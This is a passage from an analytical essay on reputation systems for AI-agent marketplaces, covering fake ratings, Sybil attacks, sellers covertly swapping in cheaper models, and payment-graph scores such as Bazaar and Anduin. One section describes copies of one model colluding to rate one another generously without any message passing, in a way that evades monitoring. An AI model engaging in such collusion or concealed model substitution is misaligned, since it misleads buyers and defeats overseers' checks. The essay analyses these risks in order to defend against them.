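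Some of this activity may not have been meant to sell anything. The pattern on Ethereum looks like sellers buying praise. Flagged reviewers there had rated 81% of the rated agents that had a valid registration file and a declared service. Where such agents also had other ratings, the flagged ones raised the score by a median of 15.9 points. On BNB Smart Chain, however, flagged ratings lowered scores by a median of 9.1 points, and on Base they hardly changed them. Flagged reviewers on Base had also rated 98.5% of the rated agents with no registration file, and a cheat gains nothing by praising an agent that buyers can't find. A program that rates everything in the registry would explain this better, and the researchers describe much of it as automated seeding.

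A buyer can discard ratings from scripts that have never used a service, whether or not the ratings were meant to deceive, because they contain no information about the service's quality. But some of these ratings may not have been meant to deceive, so 90.6% is not a good estimate of the share of reviewers who are cheats.

Fake reviews seem to be less dominant on human sites. *Fake It Till You Make It* (Luca and Zervas, 2016) relied on Yelp's own filter, which had marked about 16% of restaurant reviews as suspicious. Restaurants were more likely to have suspicious praise when they had few reviews or had recently received bad ones, and suspicious criticism increased with competition. The 16% comes from a site's filter and the 93% from a trace of funding, so we can't infer much from the gap about how much more fraud there is among agents. But almost every rated agent has few reviews, like the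 restaurants more likely to have suspicious praise, and it can get another review for less than a cent on two of the three chains.

*Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* proposes limiting the influence of each funding group and extending the ban on rating oneself to every wallet in the owner's group. This would stop careless cheats, but a careful one could withdraw money from ten exchanges and count as ten raters, while a thousand honest customers of one exchange would count as one. To avoid that, the market would need to know who the principals are, which would again require the central authority that Douceur thought necessary.

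### When the raters are AI models

A person with a simple script could do everything described so far. Raters that use AI models to judge quality may also favour certain sellers without colluding or using fake identities.

One possible cause is that models favour work like their own. A model could find a copy's style familiar, or overlook faults that its own work would have had. Current models' work still has many faults. The research group Epoch AI tests models on tasks its staff do regularly, such as graphic design and planning research projects, and grades the results by the standards it applies to people. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reported in October that the leading models scored 65% on average. Hong (2026) later tested six models for *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, and none met the employee standard.

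In a market of agents, a buyer's agent will mostly be choosing between AI sellers, so the bias that matters most is overrating work by copies of its own model compared with work by competing models. A model could overrate its own work compared with a human's without having this bias.

Even without favouritism, models can be weak judges of work that has no right answer. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) asked models to choose the better of two AI safety research proposals. It kept 92 pairs on which experienced researchers had given confident scores after discussing their disagreements. Claude Fable 5 agreed with the researchers' choice 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for another human researcher and 50% for a coin toss. Claude Opus 4.6 had generated all the proposals, so the test can't show whether judges prefer work from their own model family.

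When a judge is this uncertain, a small bias can decide many of its choices. Suppose it picks the better of two reports 60% of the time, but a liking for its own family's style shifts the odds by ten percentage points. A seller from the same family then wins 70% of the time when its report is better and 50% when it is worse. An outsider with the better report wins only half the time. (None of this affects the diesel price, which a buyer can compare with the actual price the next day.)

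The bias would do the most harm where a model's verdict releases money. Mao and colleagues describe how Virtuals' Agent Commerce Protocol holds a payment until an evaluator agent decides whether the work meets the agreed terms. They warn that an attacker who compromises the evaluator can abuse the arrangement. If evaluators prefer work from their own model family, a seller could exploit that preference without compromising the evaluator, by finding out which model it uses and writing reports with the same one.

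Copies of a model can also act together without exchanging messages. Suppose a hundred firms each run a buying agent on the same model. The firms are independent, they pay for what they rate, and their agents never communicate. But given similar work and similar instructions, the agents will tend to reach the same verdict and make the same mistakes. If the errors of any two raters have a correlation of *r*, then *k* raters reduce random error only as much as

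*k*/(1 + (*k* − 1)*r*)

independent ones. With *r* = 0.5, a hundred ratings are worth about two. With *r* = 0.1 they are worth about nine. A bias that all the copies share doesn't shrink at all, however many ratings a buyer averages.

Copies of a model could also favor each other in ratings strategically. An agent might reason that other copies face the same choice and will probably decide as it does. If it rates sellers running its own model generously, the others will too. Every copy that also sells would then benefit as if they had agreed to exchange high ratings, even though none had proposed it. The ratings alone wouldn't show whether agents had reasoned this way, because a simple preference for familiar work would produce the same ratings.

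Either way, the defences discussed above would not detect a problem. Each rater has its own principal and source of funds, and each rating is backed by a real purchase. Reid and colleagues list coordination through hidden messages as one way groups of agents could evade monitoring, but there are no hidden messages here. By the standard in *Your Agent Says Yes*, this wouldn't count as coordination, because there is no plan.

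To protect itself, a buyer could group ratings by the model behind them and limit each group's weight, much as the funding rule does with wallets. The buyer would need to know which model each rater was running when it wrote the rating, but an ERC-8004 entry contains only the owner's unverified claim about that.

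## Copies, model changes and whether past conduct predicts future conduct

Unverified claims about models matter just as much when a buyer chooses a seller. A record of past deals helps only if the seller will behave roughly as it did before. The owner of an AI agent can replace almost everything that determines the agent's behaviour without changing its number, wallet or ratings.

### What can change behind a name

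Hu and colleagues list the parts of an agent that can change separately: the model's weights (the numbers fixed by training), the code that runs the model step by step, the instructions in its prompt, the tools it may use, its stored memory, and the material it is currently working on. One name can also cover several models, one of which assigns work to the others. Most of the agents in a 2025 index ran on three model families, GPT, Claude and Gemini, so products built on the same model differed only in the other parts.

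An agent can change without its owner's knowledge. A model provider may update the model behind a web address without notice. An attacker can plant false memories in an agent just by sending it queries, and one attack that Hu and colleagues cite succeeded 98.2% of the time.

An agent's signature does not show whether its code, system prompt or tools have changed. *Internalising the Identity Primitive* (2026) describes an attack in which someone with the signing key runs different code and signs its output as the agent's. In a related attack, the key holder swaps the system prompt or the list of tools and signs the new version.

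How much a new model changes an agent depends on both the old model and the new one. In *Towards Identity-Preserving LLM Agents under Model Transition*, Kang, Hsu and colleagues (2026) gave three downloadable models the same persona, rules and memories of refusing to cut corners. Each agent first said how it would handle a conflict between policy and pressure, then chose an option in a workplace scenario, and finally responded when somebody challenged the choice. The researchers used 12 scenarios, each from a different regulated field, in 96 versions that varied the kind of pressure and whether the prompt explicitly ordered the agent to comply.

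After the challenge, the agent followed the rules 97.1% of the time on Gemma 4, 94.5% on DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash and 93.8% on GLM-5.3-Flash. Switching between GLM and DeepSeek made no measurable difference. Replacing Gemma with DeepSeek lowered the rate by 2.5 points, and replacing it with GLM lowered it by 3.3, whereas rerunning the same model changed it by at most 0.8. The 2.5-point difference is only just significant, and the researchers didn't correct for multiple comparisons. Moving from Gemma to GLM would raise the violation rate from 2.9% to 6.2%.

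Asking the agents would not have revealed the difference, because their stated commitment to the rules scored at least 4 out of 5 in every run. Telling the agent that its model had changed and that it should stick to its principles had no clear effect. The three models performed similarly to begin with, so the experiment provides little evidence about switching from a strong model to a much weaker one.

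### Switching to a cheaper model

Suppose a seller charges ten cents to summarise a shipping contract. A strong model costs it six cents per contract and gets 98% of them right, while a cheap model costs one cent and gets 80% right. The seller does 1,000 jobs with the strong model, and every buyer rates it accurately. Its beta score reaches 0.979, and it then switches to the cheap model.

A buyer that loses ten times as much from a bad deal as it gains from a good one should stop buying when the score falls below 10/11, or about 0.909. Because of the seller's old record, the score stays above that level for an average of 642 jobs after the seller switches to a weaker model. Over those jobs, the seller saves about $32, and about 128 buyers get a wrong summary, compared with 13 if it had kept the strong model.

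Time decay would catch the switch much sooner. With *λ* = 0.1, the average score falls below the threshold after five jobs. But a single mistake would also push an honest seller from 0.98 to 0.88, and a seller that is right 98% of the time makes one mistake every fifty jobs.

The seller can also switch models for only some of its jobs. *API-TAIL* (2026) studies services that answer a random share of requests with a cheaper model, and describes small shares as hard to detect and economically important. In this example, the seller could use the cheap model for 39% of its jobs indefinitely and still meet the buyer's threshold for average success rate.

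A seller that moves some jobs to a cheaper model could keep its ratings unchanged by choosing which customers get that model. ERC-8004 publishes each rater's address, so the seller could use the strong model for wallets that leave ratings and the cheap one for wallets that never do.

Some sellers of access to AI models seem to make such substitutions. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Real Money, Fake Models*, tested 24 services from three unofficial resellers. Eleven failed a fingerprint test, which compares a service's answers to chosen questions with those of known models. On a set of medical questions, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 83.8% when accessed through Google, but about 37% through the resellers. Failing the fingerprint test suggests substitution but doesn't prove it, and other faults could also have lowered the medical scores. *KBF* (2026), using a different test, flagged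 7 of 28 services, mostly ones that claimed to offer expensive proprietary models.

These resellers provide access to models, not finished agents, but an honest agent owner might buy from one of them and unknowingly deliver the cheap model's work. A change can also improve an agent, and its old record then makes it look worse than it is.

### A thousand copies

Suppose the firm runs a thousand copies of its contract agent on the strong model, and each copy does one job a day. A record shared by all the copies has 1,000 ratings by the first evening, whereas copies with their own names have one rating each. A new name needs ten clean deals to pass the ten-to-one rule, so no separately named copy passes before the tenth day, and 18% of the copies will have made a mistake by then.

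The shared ratings contain less information than you would expect from their number. Mittal (2026), in *Capability Advertisement as a Market for Lemons*, points out that agents with a common origin are likely to make identical mistakes on identical tasks. A thousand good summaries of simple contracts may be no help in predicting that every copy would misread an unusual clause.

A shared record can also hide a fault in one copy. If an attacker corrupts one copy's memory so that it gets every job wrong, the shared success rate falls by only about 0.1 percentage points, even though every buyer who gets that copy loses. A separate record for each copy would expose the fault within a few deals.

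The choice also affects the principal's incentive to be honest. Using the earlier figures for the value of honesty, if each copy does one dollar of business per period and *β* = 0.95, a copy's honest future is worth $1.20, and the principal could steal 70 cents through it. With separate names, stealing would cost the principal the $1.20, unless buyers who leave that copy go to another of the principal's copies. If half of them do, the principal loses only 60 cents, so stealing 70 cents is profitable.

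With a shared record, the same 70-cent theft puts $1,200 of future income at risk. The principal could instead steal through all the copies on the same day and take $700. That still doesn't pay at *β* = 0.95, but it does at *β* = 0.9, where the future income from honest trading is worth only $600.

A shared record deters small thefts only if buyers react strongly to a single theft. If they do, the other 999 copies can lose their trade because one was hijacked. Together the copies also make about 20 honest mistakes a day, so buyers would need a way to tell theft from error, which a numerical rating doesn't provide. A separate record for each copy would help to find faults, and a shared record for the principal would help to discourage theft.

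Under ERC-8004, the owner decides whether copies of an agent share an ID number. An honest firm gains from having its copies share one, because it builds a record faster, while a firm that plans to cheat gains from keeping them separate. Separate registrations are therefore a mild warning sign, though a platform may have good reason to register a separate copy for each customer.

### The case that reputation cannot work for agents

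Hu and colleagues go further and argue that reputation is "structurally inapplicable" to agents built on language models. They start from the premise that reputation both informs buyers and punishes sellers. They argue that this depends on eight conditions, and that four features of language-model agents break them:

- **Replaceable parts.** No single component makes it the same agent, so a name doesn't pick out anything that behaves consistently.
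- **An unstable persona.** A new prompt can make the same weights act like a different character, and a long conversation can shift the character without anyone intending it.
- **Detachable memory.** The weights stay fixed while the agent is in use. It can remember a punishment only in its notes, which its operator can erase.
- **Easy copying.** A punished agent can come back in seconds as an identical copy.

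The table lists the eight conditions and the features said to break them. The last column, which isn't in the paper, covers whether each condition could hold for the principal instead.

| Condition | Features said to break it | Could it hold for the principal? |
|---|---|---|
| The rated party persists | Replaceable parts, copying | Yes, if ratings attach to a verified principal |
| Past behaviour predicts future behaviour | Replaceable parts, persona | Only until something important changes |
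| The same party keeps trading | Replaceable parts, persona | Yes, if it plans to stay in business |
| Both sides remember | Memory, copying | Yes, through accounts and public records |
| Others can see how it behaved | Replaceable parts, persona | Only for work that buyers can check |
| A bad reputation hurts | Memory, copying | Yes, through lost income |
| A new identity is expensive | Replaceable parts, copying | Only where checks or fees make it so |
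| Others learn from its punishment | Memory, copying | Yes, other principals can see who loses trade |

Hu and colleagues trace all eight conditions to the human body, which persists, suffers and is hard to copy. They compare agents to people with dissociative identity disorder, whose personalities may not share memories. Courts have never settled whether to hold each personality responsible, treat the personalities as symptoms, or hold the person's body responsible whichever personality acted.

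They conclude that a high score does harm, because users trust the agent with more important work and the operator can point to the score when something goes wrong. They propose replacing reputation with constraints set in advance. A system would tie the agent's identity to its exact configuration, check its actions against its declared behaviour as it works, and automatically restrict or stop it if it departs from that behaviour. One simple constraint is a spending cap that the agent can't exceed.

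### Punishing the principal instead

The most serious objection is that only the principal has to be punished. In the earlier formula, honesty is more profitable when the income from future trade is worth more than a theft, whether or not the software minds losing that income. If bad ratings drive away the contract seller's customers, its owner has a reason to go back to the strong model, regardless of what the agent remembers.

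Hu and colleagues accept that this works for today's services with identifiable operators. They expect it to work less well as agents pass tasks to other agents, because the person blamed may have understood or controlled little of what happened. It fails completely when an agent has no principal, for example because another agent created it or its owner abandoned it. They think the market is moving in this direction, and cite agents that already control their own blockchain wallets.

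That is a forecast about who will run agents, and they don't estimate how many agents have no principal. A principal can also replace an agent without understanding why it failed. Their reply is strongest for agents whose earnings go to nobody identifiable, and a buyer can avoid those agents by asking for a verified principal.

Another objection is that firms replace their staff and keep their reputations. Hu and colleagues answer that a firm's reputation depends on people, because shareholders lose money and executives can be prosecuted. But this supports the objection, since an agent's principal also loses money. One important difference is still that an agent's owner can change the model behind a thousand copies at once, while a firm rarely replaces all its staff overnight.

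They also argue that better technology may not solve the problem. Safer models may have steadier personas, but their parts would still be replaceable and easy to copy. Models that keep learning might remember a punishment, but their behaviour would also keep changing, so old ratings would be less useful to buyers.

Reputation is also more useful as information than the argument implies. A seller's ratings can warn buyers even when the seller doesn't care about them, as with the broken scraper. Fixed weights even help, because an agent whose parts stay the same may be more consistent than a person. In Kang and colleagues' experiment, rerunning an unchanged agent gave nearly the same compliance rate.

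Several of the conditions are also matters of degree. Hu and colleagues cite a result by Nowak and Sigmund that people can sustain cooperation with strangers if the chance of knowing a stranger's reputation is greater than the cost of helping divided by the benefit. If help costs 2 and is worth 10, that chance must be above one in five. They also cite Cheng and Friedman's proof that Sybil identities can defeat any useful reputation system that is symmetric, meaning that it treats all identities alike. The proof doesn't cover a system that gives extra weight to verified principals, because such a system isn't symmetric.

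Their own remedy includes resetting an agent's reputation whenever its configuration changes. This makes sense only if buyers can learn something about an agent from its reputation between changes.

The premise about replaceable parts holds because a rating under ERC-8004 is attached to an ID number and doesn't reliably show what is running behind it. The premise about copying holds wherever new names are free. Hu and colleagues are also right that an agent can behave well on thousands of small deals and then cheat on a large one, and that an attacker who hijacks a well-rated agent can exploit its reputation without caring about losing it. These are good reasons to distrust a score on its own, but they don't show that reputation is useless when buyers know the principal and can see when the agent changes.

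### How the law might count agents

Punishing the principal may not be enough if the agent pursues aims of its own. Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026), in *How to Count AIs*, distinguish "thin" identity, which links an AI's action to a human, from "thick" identity, which identifies an AI or a group of AIs with its own stable goals. They compare relying on thin identity alone to a legal system that could hold only Wal-Mart liable for an employee's murderous rampage, even though the company can't watch every employee and the employee can always decide not to kill anyone.

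Punishing the right agent requires knowing how many agents there are. One example is a pair of twins, Anna and Betty, where Anna always gets the blame. If Betty doesn't care about Anna, punishing Anna won't deter Betty. If each twin is happy as long as either succeeds, punishing one leaves the other free to carry on, so the law has to punish both. Copies that earn money for the same principal resemble the twins in the second case, which is a reason to make them share the consequences of a theft.

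Arbel and colleagues propose a new legal entity, the "algorithmic corporation" or A-corp, with publicly disclosed human owners and AI managers. It would have its own property and a unique identifier, and could make contracts and be sued. One or more AIs would receive its master key and could issue limited permissions to others, such as to spend up to $100. Every action signed under those permissions would count as the A-corp's, and it couldn't escape responsibility by saying that one copy had gone too far. The A-corp would continue to exist as models and copies were added or removed.

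Ratings could attach to an A-corp, which would be more durable than a model or a wallet. The arrangement also doesn't require software to feel punishment. Any agent with a goal needs money and computing power, so Arbel and colleagues expect AI managers to protect the A-corp's assets and share control only with AIs whose goals match theirs. A-corps that choose those AIs badly would run out of money.

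That part of the proposal is a prediction about how AIs will behave. A principal might also set up a thousand A-corps and discard them one at a time. Arbel and colleagues think the costs of registering and funding each one would discourage this, so the proposal depends on those costs being high compared with what a cheat can steal. An A-corp can change its model overnight, so buyers would still need to know when it does.

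### Recording and checking changes

The simplest remedy is to record the model version each rating refers to. *The Moving Target* (2026), an audit of successive releases of open-source models, warns against assuming that a trust score for one release applies to the next. It recommends giving the exact version and test date, and makes an exception for releases that republish identical weights. Mittal proposes that an agent's listing give its version, its measured reliability and an expiry date, perhaps thirty days away. A new version would cancel the earlier evidence until the agent passed new tests.

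Those tests could be tasks whose answers the buyer already knows. In the contract example, the strong model has an 82% chance of getting ten in a row right, and the cheap one has 11%. Ten tests at ten cents each cost a dollar, which is too much to spend on one summary but reasonable if many buyers share the results. A seller that recognises the tests can use the strong model for them, so the tests should look like ordinary orders.

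A full reset gives sellers a reason to hide model changes, because a seller that discloses one loses its 1,000 ratings. Discounting the old ratings instead weakens that incentive. If buyers count each old rating as one fiftieth of a new one, the contract seller's score falls only from 0.979 to 0.936, which is still above the threshold. But if the new model is the cheap one, the average score drops below the threshold after six jobs, instead of the 643 it would take with old ratings at full weight. In Gatta and colleagues' terms, the discount mostly reduces the depth of the record and leaves its score nearly intact, whereas starting under a new name resets both.

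*AI Identity* (2026) proposes a more gradual version, in which confidence in an agent's identity falls as its behaviour departs from what it declared. None of this needs to erase the principal's record of honesty, and a firm that announces a change gives buyers a small reason to trust it more.

Buyers can look for undeclared changes by fingerprinting the model. *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026) reports tests in which an audit flagged a substituted model 78% of the time and a small, honest change of settings 8% of the time. If one seller in ten substitutes its model and the others all make such small changes, nearly half the flags will fall on honest sellers. The audit also flagged 61% of cases in which the same model switched between minimum and high reasoning effort. A buyer paying for careful work might want to know about that switch, even though it isn't a substitution.

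Fingerprinting needs answers detailed enough to reveal the model's characteristic patterns, so it wouldn't work on an answer that gives only a diesel price. *Real Money, Fake Models* also warns that a service can switch models after passing the test.

Attestation provides technical evidence of what software is running. In *Binding Agent ID* (2025), the agent's program serves as its identity. The owner records a fingerprint of the approved configuration on a blockchain. The agent produces cryptographic proofs that the registered program is running and that its configuration matches the record, without revealing the contents. If the owner changes the code, the proofs no longer match. In *Distributed General-Purpose Agent Networks*, Zhang, Ma and colleagues (2026) built a prototype to measure the resources needed to produce such proofs, but left the cost of using them on a blockchain for later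 work.

Many agents send their questions to a model on another company's servers. A proof about the agent's own program can show that the program sent the question, but not which model answered. *Governing Dynamic Capabilities* (2026) describes a check that reruns the declared model on the same input and compares the results. The checker needs access to the same version of the model and sees the prompts, which may be confidential. A cryptographic proof can hide the prompts, but buyers then have to trust that whoever reran the model used the right one.

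Someone also has to decide which changes to an agent should reset its record. Hu and colleagues list this as an open problem. If every new memory triggers a reset, an agent that learns from each job loses its record after every deal, but if memory is exempt, an attacker can corrupt it without triggering one. In the diesel seller's case, the port's website could change its layout and break the scraper while the seller's code, model and prompt stay the same. The attestation would still pass, and only a buyer that checked the price would find the fault.

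## Ratings computed from who has paid whom

Fake ratings work because a public score gives a cheat's wallets the same weight as everyone else's. A buyer can avoid this by starting from its own purchases. The freight company's agent already pays a few data sellers that have served it well, so it could give weight to those sellers' other customers and ignore wallets unconnected to any of them. A buyer with other suppliers would then see a different score for the same seller.

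### Copying the whole market

Cheng and Friedman (2005), in *Sybilproof reputation mechanisms*, gave the proof mentioned in the previous section, that Sybil identities can defeat any useful symmetric score. Relabelling the participants leaves every reputation under such a score unchanged, as Traupman, a computer scientist at Berkeley, puts it, so only the pattern of ratings or payments matters. (A score that ranks everybody equally is safe, but it tells a buyer nothing.)

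In the proof, a cheat copies the market by opening one new wallet for every participant and repeating every recorded payment between the new wallets. The records then contain two identical halves with no payments between them. A score that depends only on the pattern of payments must be the same for the best real seller and its copy, so the cheat now owns an identity that ties for first place.

On x402, a full copy would cost roughly $355,583 in fees, based on Ling and colleagues' estimate for reproducing every payment on Base, but a cheat would rarely need one. *Network Economics*, a set of lecture slides by Loiseau (2016), gives a stronger version of the theorem, in which no symmetric score is safe even if the cheat can add only one identity.

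The theorem doesn't cover scores that start from a particular trader. The copied half has no link to the freight company or its suppliers, so a score that follows payments outward from the freight company never reaches it.

### EigenTrust and its trusted peers

EigenTrust, designed in 2003 for file-sharing networks, starts from a few computers that everyone agrees to trust. Each computer divides one unit of trust among the others that have sent it genuine files. A computer's score is the sum of the shares it receives, each weighted by the score of the computer that gave it. Because every score depends on the others, the system recalculates them until they settle, much as Google's PageRank did for web pages. In each round, a fixed part of the trust goes back to the pre-trusted computers. In *Achieving Sybil-Proofness in Distributed Work Systems*, Stannat, Ileri and colleagues (2021) don't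 consider EigenTrust fully distributed, because somebody has to choose those computers.

Trust that circulates can also build up in a loop. Stannat and colleagues describe an attack on a close relative, personalised PageRank, in which a cheat adds one identity and two very heavy links, one in each direction. Suppose 10% of all trust returns to the starting point each round, and honest participants send the cheat an amount *x*. If the cheat passes its trust on to others and none comes back, it scores 0.9*x*. If it passes everything to its second identity, which passes everything back, its score *t* satisfies

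*t* = 0.9(*x* + 0.9*t*),

which gives *t* ≈ 4.7*x*. One extra wallet has multiplied the score by five.

### Maximum flow and cuts

A flow-based score doesn't have this weakness, because no more can flow out of a loop than flowed in. Post, Shah and Mislove's *Bazaar* proposed such a score in 2011 for marketplaces like eBay, where one cheat had opened 260 accounts, faked positive feedback and stolen over $717,000 from more than 5,000 people.

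Bazaar links two users once they complete a trade, and weights the link by the total value of their successful trades. Suppose a buyer has traded $6 with A and $5 with B. A has traded $2 with a seller the buyer doesn't know, and B has traded $9 with that seller. A route can carry only as much as its smallest link, so the route through A can carry $2 and the route through B can carry $5. The maximum flow from buyer to seller is therefore $7. If the purchase costs more than that, Bazaar flags it as possibly fraudulent.

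A cut divides the participants into two groups, with the buyer in one and the seller in the other. Its capacity is the sum of the links between the groups.

| Buyer's group | Links that cross | Capacity |
|---|---|---|
| Buyer | $6 + $5 | $11 |
| Buyer and A | $2 + $5 | $7 |
| Buyer and B | $6 + $9 | $15 |
| Buyer, A and B | $2 + $9 | $11 |

All flow from buyer to seller has to cross every cut, so it can't exceed the smallest one. The maximum flow always equals the smallest cut, by a standard theorem, and here both are $7.

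Sybil identities don't help a cheat, because trade among them doesn't increase the flow from an honest buyer. In an example from Post and colleagues, a cheat has five identities that have recorded invented trades of up to $500 with one another, but only one of them has traded with an honest user, for $5. Because all the invented trade is on the cheat's side of that $5 link, the flow from an honest buyer would still be at most $5 even if the cheat opened a thousand more identities.

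While a purchase is in progress, Bazaar puts its price on hold along the routes that supported it. A seller therefore can't use one good record to take fifty orders before the first complaint arrives. If the buyer complains, the hold becomes permanent. In total, a cheat can steal no more than the value of its successful trades with honest users. Post and colleagues simulated the system on 90 days of trade in five categories of eBay's UK site, with almost 8.9 million purchases. It would have flagged more than £164,000 of purchases that later received negative feedback, and they report that it rarely interfered with honest trades.

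A complaint also reduces the buyer's own links. Post and colleagues see this as a safeguard against false complaints, but it discourages true ones as well. A cheated buyer that says nothing gets its links back when the deadline passes and can avoid that seller in future, so complaining mostly protects others.

Extra identities can still help an agent by lowering a rival's score. Suppose, in a version with one-way trust, that the buyer trusts V for $3 and W for $1, and V trusts W for $3. W scores 4 and V scores 3. V then splits in two, keeping the buyer's trust on one identity and moving its own trust in W to another that nobody trusts. W's score falls to 1, and V ranks first with its score still at 3. Loiseau accordingly lists maximum flow as protecting the value of a score but not its rank. Stannat and colleagues say it protects both, which this example contradicts.

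They also point out that many identities can share one good link. With the $5 link above, each of a thousand identities could have a score of 5, so a buyer that treated each score as a separate spending limit could lose $5,000. Bazaar's holds prevent this, since every purchase would draw on the same $5, but a system that only ranks sellers has no holds.

### How Anduin ranks sellers

Anduin, which Ramji and colleagues at the stablecoin issuer Circle published in November 2026, ranks unfamiliar sellers using only past payments. Bazaar, by contrast, needs buyers to report how their purchases turned out, and it gives only a yes or no on a proposed purchase.

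Suppose the freight company pays a weather service. Other customers of the weather service also pay a seller of tide tables, which the freight company has never used. The tide-table seller then becomes a candidate, through a path with three links:

buyer → known seller → fellow customer → candidate.

Each link has a weight based on recent payments, such as the total in dollars over the last 90 days. Anduin ignores longer paths, so a seller that no fellow customer has paid gets no score.

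Simpler scores based on these paths are easy to cheat. If the score counts fellow customers, a cheat can open many wallets that each make a tiny payment to the weather service and another to the cheat's own listing. If it adds up what fellow customers spend with the candidate, one wallet is enough, because the cheat can pay itself a large sum and keep the money. Anduin's three ratings instead cap each fellow customer's contribution based on what that customer has paid to sellers the buyer already uses.

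Ramji and colleagues illustrate these ratings with a buyer that has paid $4 to a known seller. Two other customers have paid both that seller and the candidate. One has paid $8 to each, and the other has paid $1 to each.

| Rating | What happens to the buyer's $4 | Candidate's score |
|---|---|---|
| Flow | Both fellow customers share it, as in Bazaar | 4 |
| Sum | Each gets a separate $4; the first can use all of it and the second only $1 | 5 |
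| Amplified | The two $4 allowances form a pool of $8, and the first customer can use any part of it | 8 |

The flow rating can't exceed what the buyer has spent with its known sellers. That is a strong limit, but it makes many candidates reach the same maximum rating, and 78% of buyers in the test had ties. In the other two ratings, several fellow customers count as more evidence than one.

### Why a high score costs money

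Suppose a cheat wants to promote a seller it owns. Ramji and colleagues assume that the buyer has never paid any seller the cheat controls, and that no honest customer has paid the promoted seller. Every path from the buyer to that seller then passes through a fellow customer the cheat controls. To become a fellow customer, the cheat's wallet has to pay one of the buyer's known sellers, and the cheat doesn't get that money back.

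Under all three ratings, a cheat must pay honest sellers at least $20 to get a score of 20, however many wallets it opens. Let *m* be the total that the cheat's wallets have paid to the buyer's known sellers. The links from those sellers to the cheat's wallets form a cut with capacity *m*, so the flow rating can't exceed *m*. The amplified rating can't exceed *m* either, because it enlarges only the buyer's own links, which lie before the cut. In the sum rating, each wallet contributes at most what it paid to the known sellers, so together the wallets contribute at most *m*.

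The cheat gets $20 worth of weather data for its $20, so if it has any use for the data, the attack's net cost is less than $20.

The first assumption matters a great deal. Suppose the cheat sells the freight company one honest weather report for a cent. The weather listing is now a known seller, and payments to it go back to the cheat. The cheat opens a thousand wallets and has each pay one cent to the weather listing and one cent to a second listing that sells invented diesel prices. By the formulas, the second listing's sum and amplified ratings both reach $10, and the only cost is the fees for 2,000 payments, which x402 facilitators usually cover. The flow rating stays at one cent because it can't exceed what the freight company has paid. A buyer could reduce this risk by leaving out known sellers it has paid very little, or by capping how much any one known seller can add to a score.

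### Testing Anduin on x402 payments

Ramji and colleagues collected 66.1 million x402 payments and built the graph from the 24.4 million made in the 90 days to 21 June 2026. They kept the 3,649 sellers that at least two buyers had paid. In the next 30 days, 813 buyers paid one of these sellers for the first time. For each buyer, they checked where Anduin had ranked the new seller. The average list had 381 candidates, so a random guess would put the right one first about once in 400 tries.

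To measure resistance to attack, they added a fake seller to the graph and calculated the least a cheat would have to spend to raise it to a given place on all 813 lists, assuming a network fee of 1.7 cents per payment. For Anduin's three ratings, both the attack costs and the accuracy figures below weight each link by dollars paid plus fees.

| Rating | Put the right seller first | Cost of first place | Top 5 | Top 10 | Top 25 |
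|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total use | 3.7% | $217,539 | $7,350 | $848 | $310 |
| Fellow customers' spending | 12.1% | $0.02 | $0.02 | $0.02 | $0.02 |
| Number of fellow customers | 23.2% | $358 | $138 | $100 | $50 |
| Anduin, flow | 4.8% | $4,673 | $2,420 | $1,701 | $898 |
| Anduin, sum | 20.0% | $4,330 | $1,420 | $961 | $494 |
| Anduin, amplified | 22.8% | $8,259 | $1,661 | $1,145 | $554 |

The amplified rating is about as accurate as counting fellow customers, since the gap of 0.4 percentage points is only three buyers out of 813. With a different weighting that dampens large payments, the amplified rating reaches 23.6% and moves slightly ahead. Anduin's advantage is that manipulation costs more, with a cost 23 times higher for first place and about 11 times higher for the top 25.

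Total use looks very expensive to manipulate only because overtaking the leading seller would incur 12.8 million fees. A cheat doesn't pay those fees if a facilitator covers them, and reaching a lower rank costs far less.

The 813 buyers had spent $41,331 in total. Under the amplified rating, first place costs 20% of that, a place in the top five costs 4%, and a place in the top 25 costs 1.3%. If agents always take the first seller, a cheat has to pay the 20%. If they pick the cheapest of the first five, the cheat needs to pay only 4%, and it can then easily offer the lowest price because invented data costs nothing to produce.

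A cheat can also target particular buyers. The largest buyer had spent $12,612, and first place on that buyer's list alone costs $291, or 2.3% of that amount. Capturing the 79 largest buyers, who account for 91% of the spending, costs $5,490. The study's attack costs are for promoting a single seller, but because no money is locked up, the cheat can then reuse the same wallets to raise a second and third listing for little more than the extra fees.

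Making attackers wait may protect a rating better than making them spend money. When Ramji and colleagues weighted links by the number of separate days on which a buyer had paid a seller, the amplified rating put the right seller first for 25.5% of buyers, its best result. A script can make a thousand payments in a minute, but it needs a month to make payments on thirty different days. Ramji and colleagues left this version out of the attack test because they had no way to put a price on waiting.

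### What a payment doesn't show

Anduin predicts which seller a buyer will pay next. That is some evidence of quality if buyers tend to return to good sellers and avoid bad ones, but the test didn't check what any seller delivered.

A payment to a cheat counts in the cheat's favour. If the freight company pays for an invented diesel price, discovers this a day later and never returns, its payment still stays in the graph for 90 days and raises the diesel seller's rating for every other customer of the weather service. Single payments are common, and the graph doesn't show whether the customer was cheated or was satisfied and had no further need. Weighting by days helps somewhat, since a buyer that found the data useless is unlikely to pay on ten different days.

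The security proof also doesn't cover sellers that earn real customers and then turn dishonest. Payments from honest buyers raise a seller's score without the seller spending any money. Examples include exit scams on darknet markets and the contract seller that switches to a cheaper model. Anduin would keep recommending both kinds of seller until the old payments to them dropped out of the window.

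Anduin can't rank sellers for new buyers until they have paid at least one. A single payment is enough, but the thousand-wallet attack exploits lists based on one supplier. New sellers have no score until a fellow customer tries them. Ramji and colleagues suggest that new buyers begin with a curated list, which brings back a gatekeeper for the first few purchases.

The test population is also small and unusual. Few buyers paid anyone in the following month, and 813 of those tried an established seller new to them. Ramji and colleagues removed payments from a wallet to itself, but Ling and colleagues found that most x402 payments on Base moved within linked groups of wallets. If one operator runs many of the 813 wallets on the same routine, each wallet's next purchase is easy to predict from the others', and the accuracy is weaker evidence of how well the method predicts independent buyers'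 choices. The study doesn't report how many of the 813 had a common owner.

### Limiting losses with AgentValve

Even a ranking that is hard to manipulate doesn't limit how much a buyer loses when the ranking is wrong. AgentValve, the contract by Zhang and colleagues, limits that loss by reserving trust for each payment. It takes this method of reserving trust, and its treatment of good, neutral and bad ratings, from Bazaar, but it runs on a blockchain and so needs no marketplace operator.

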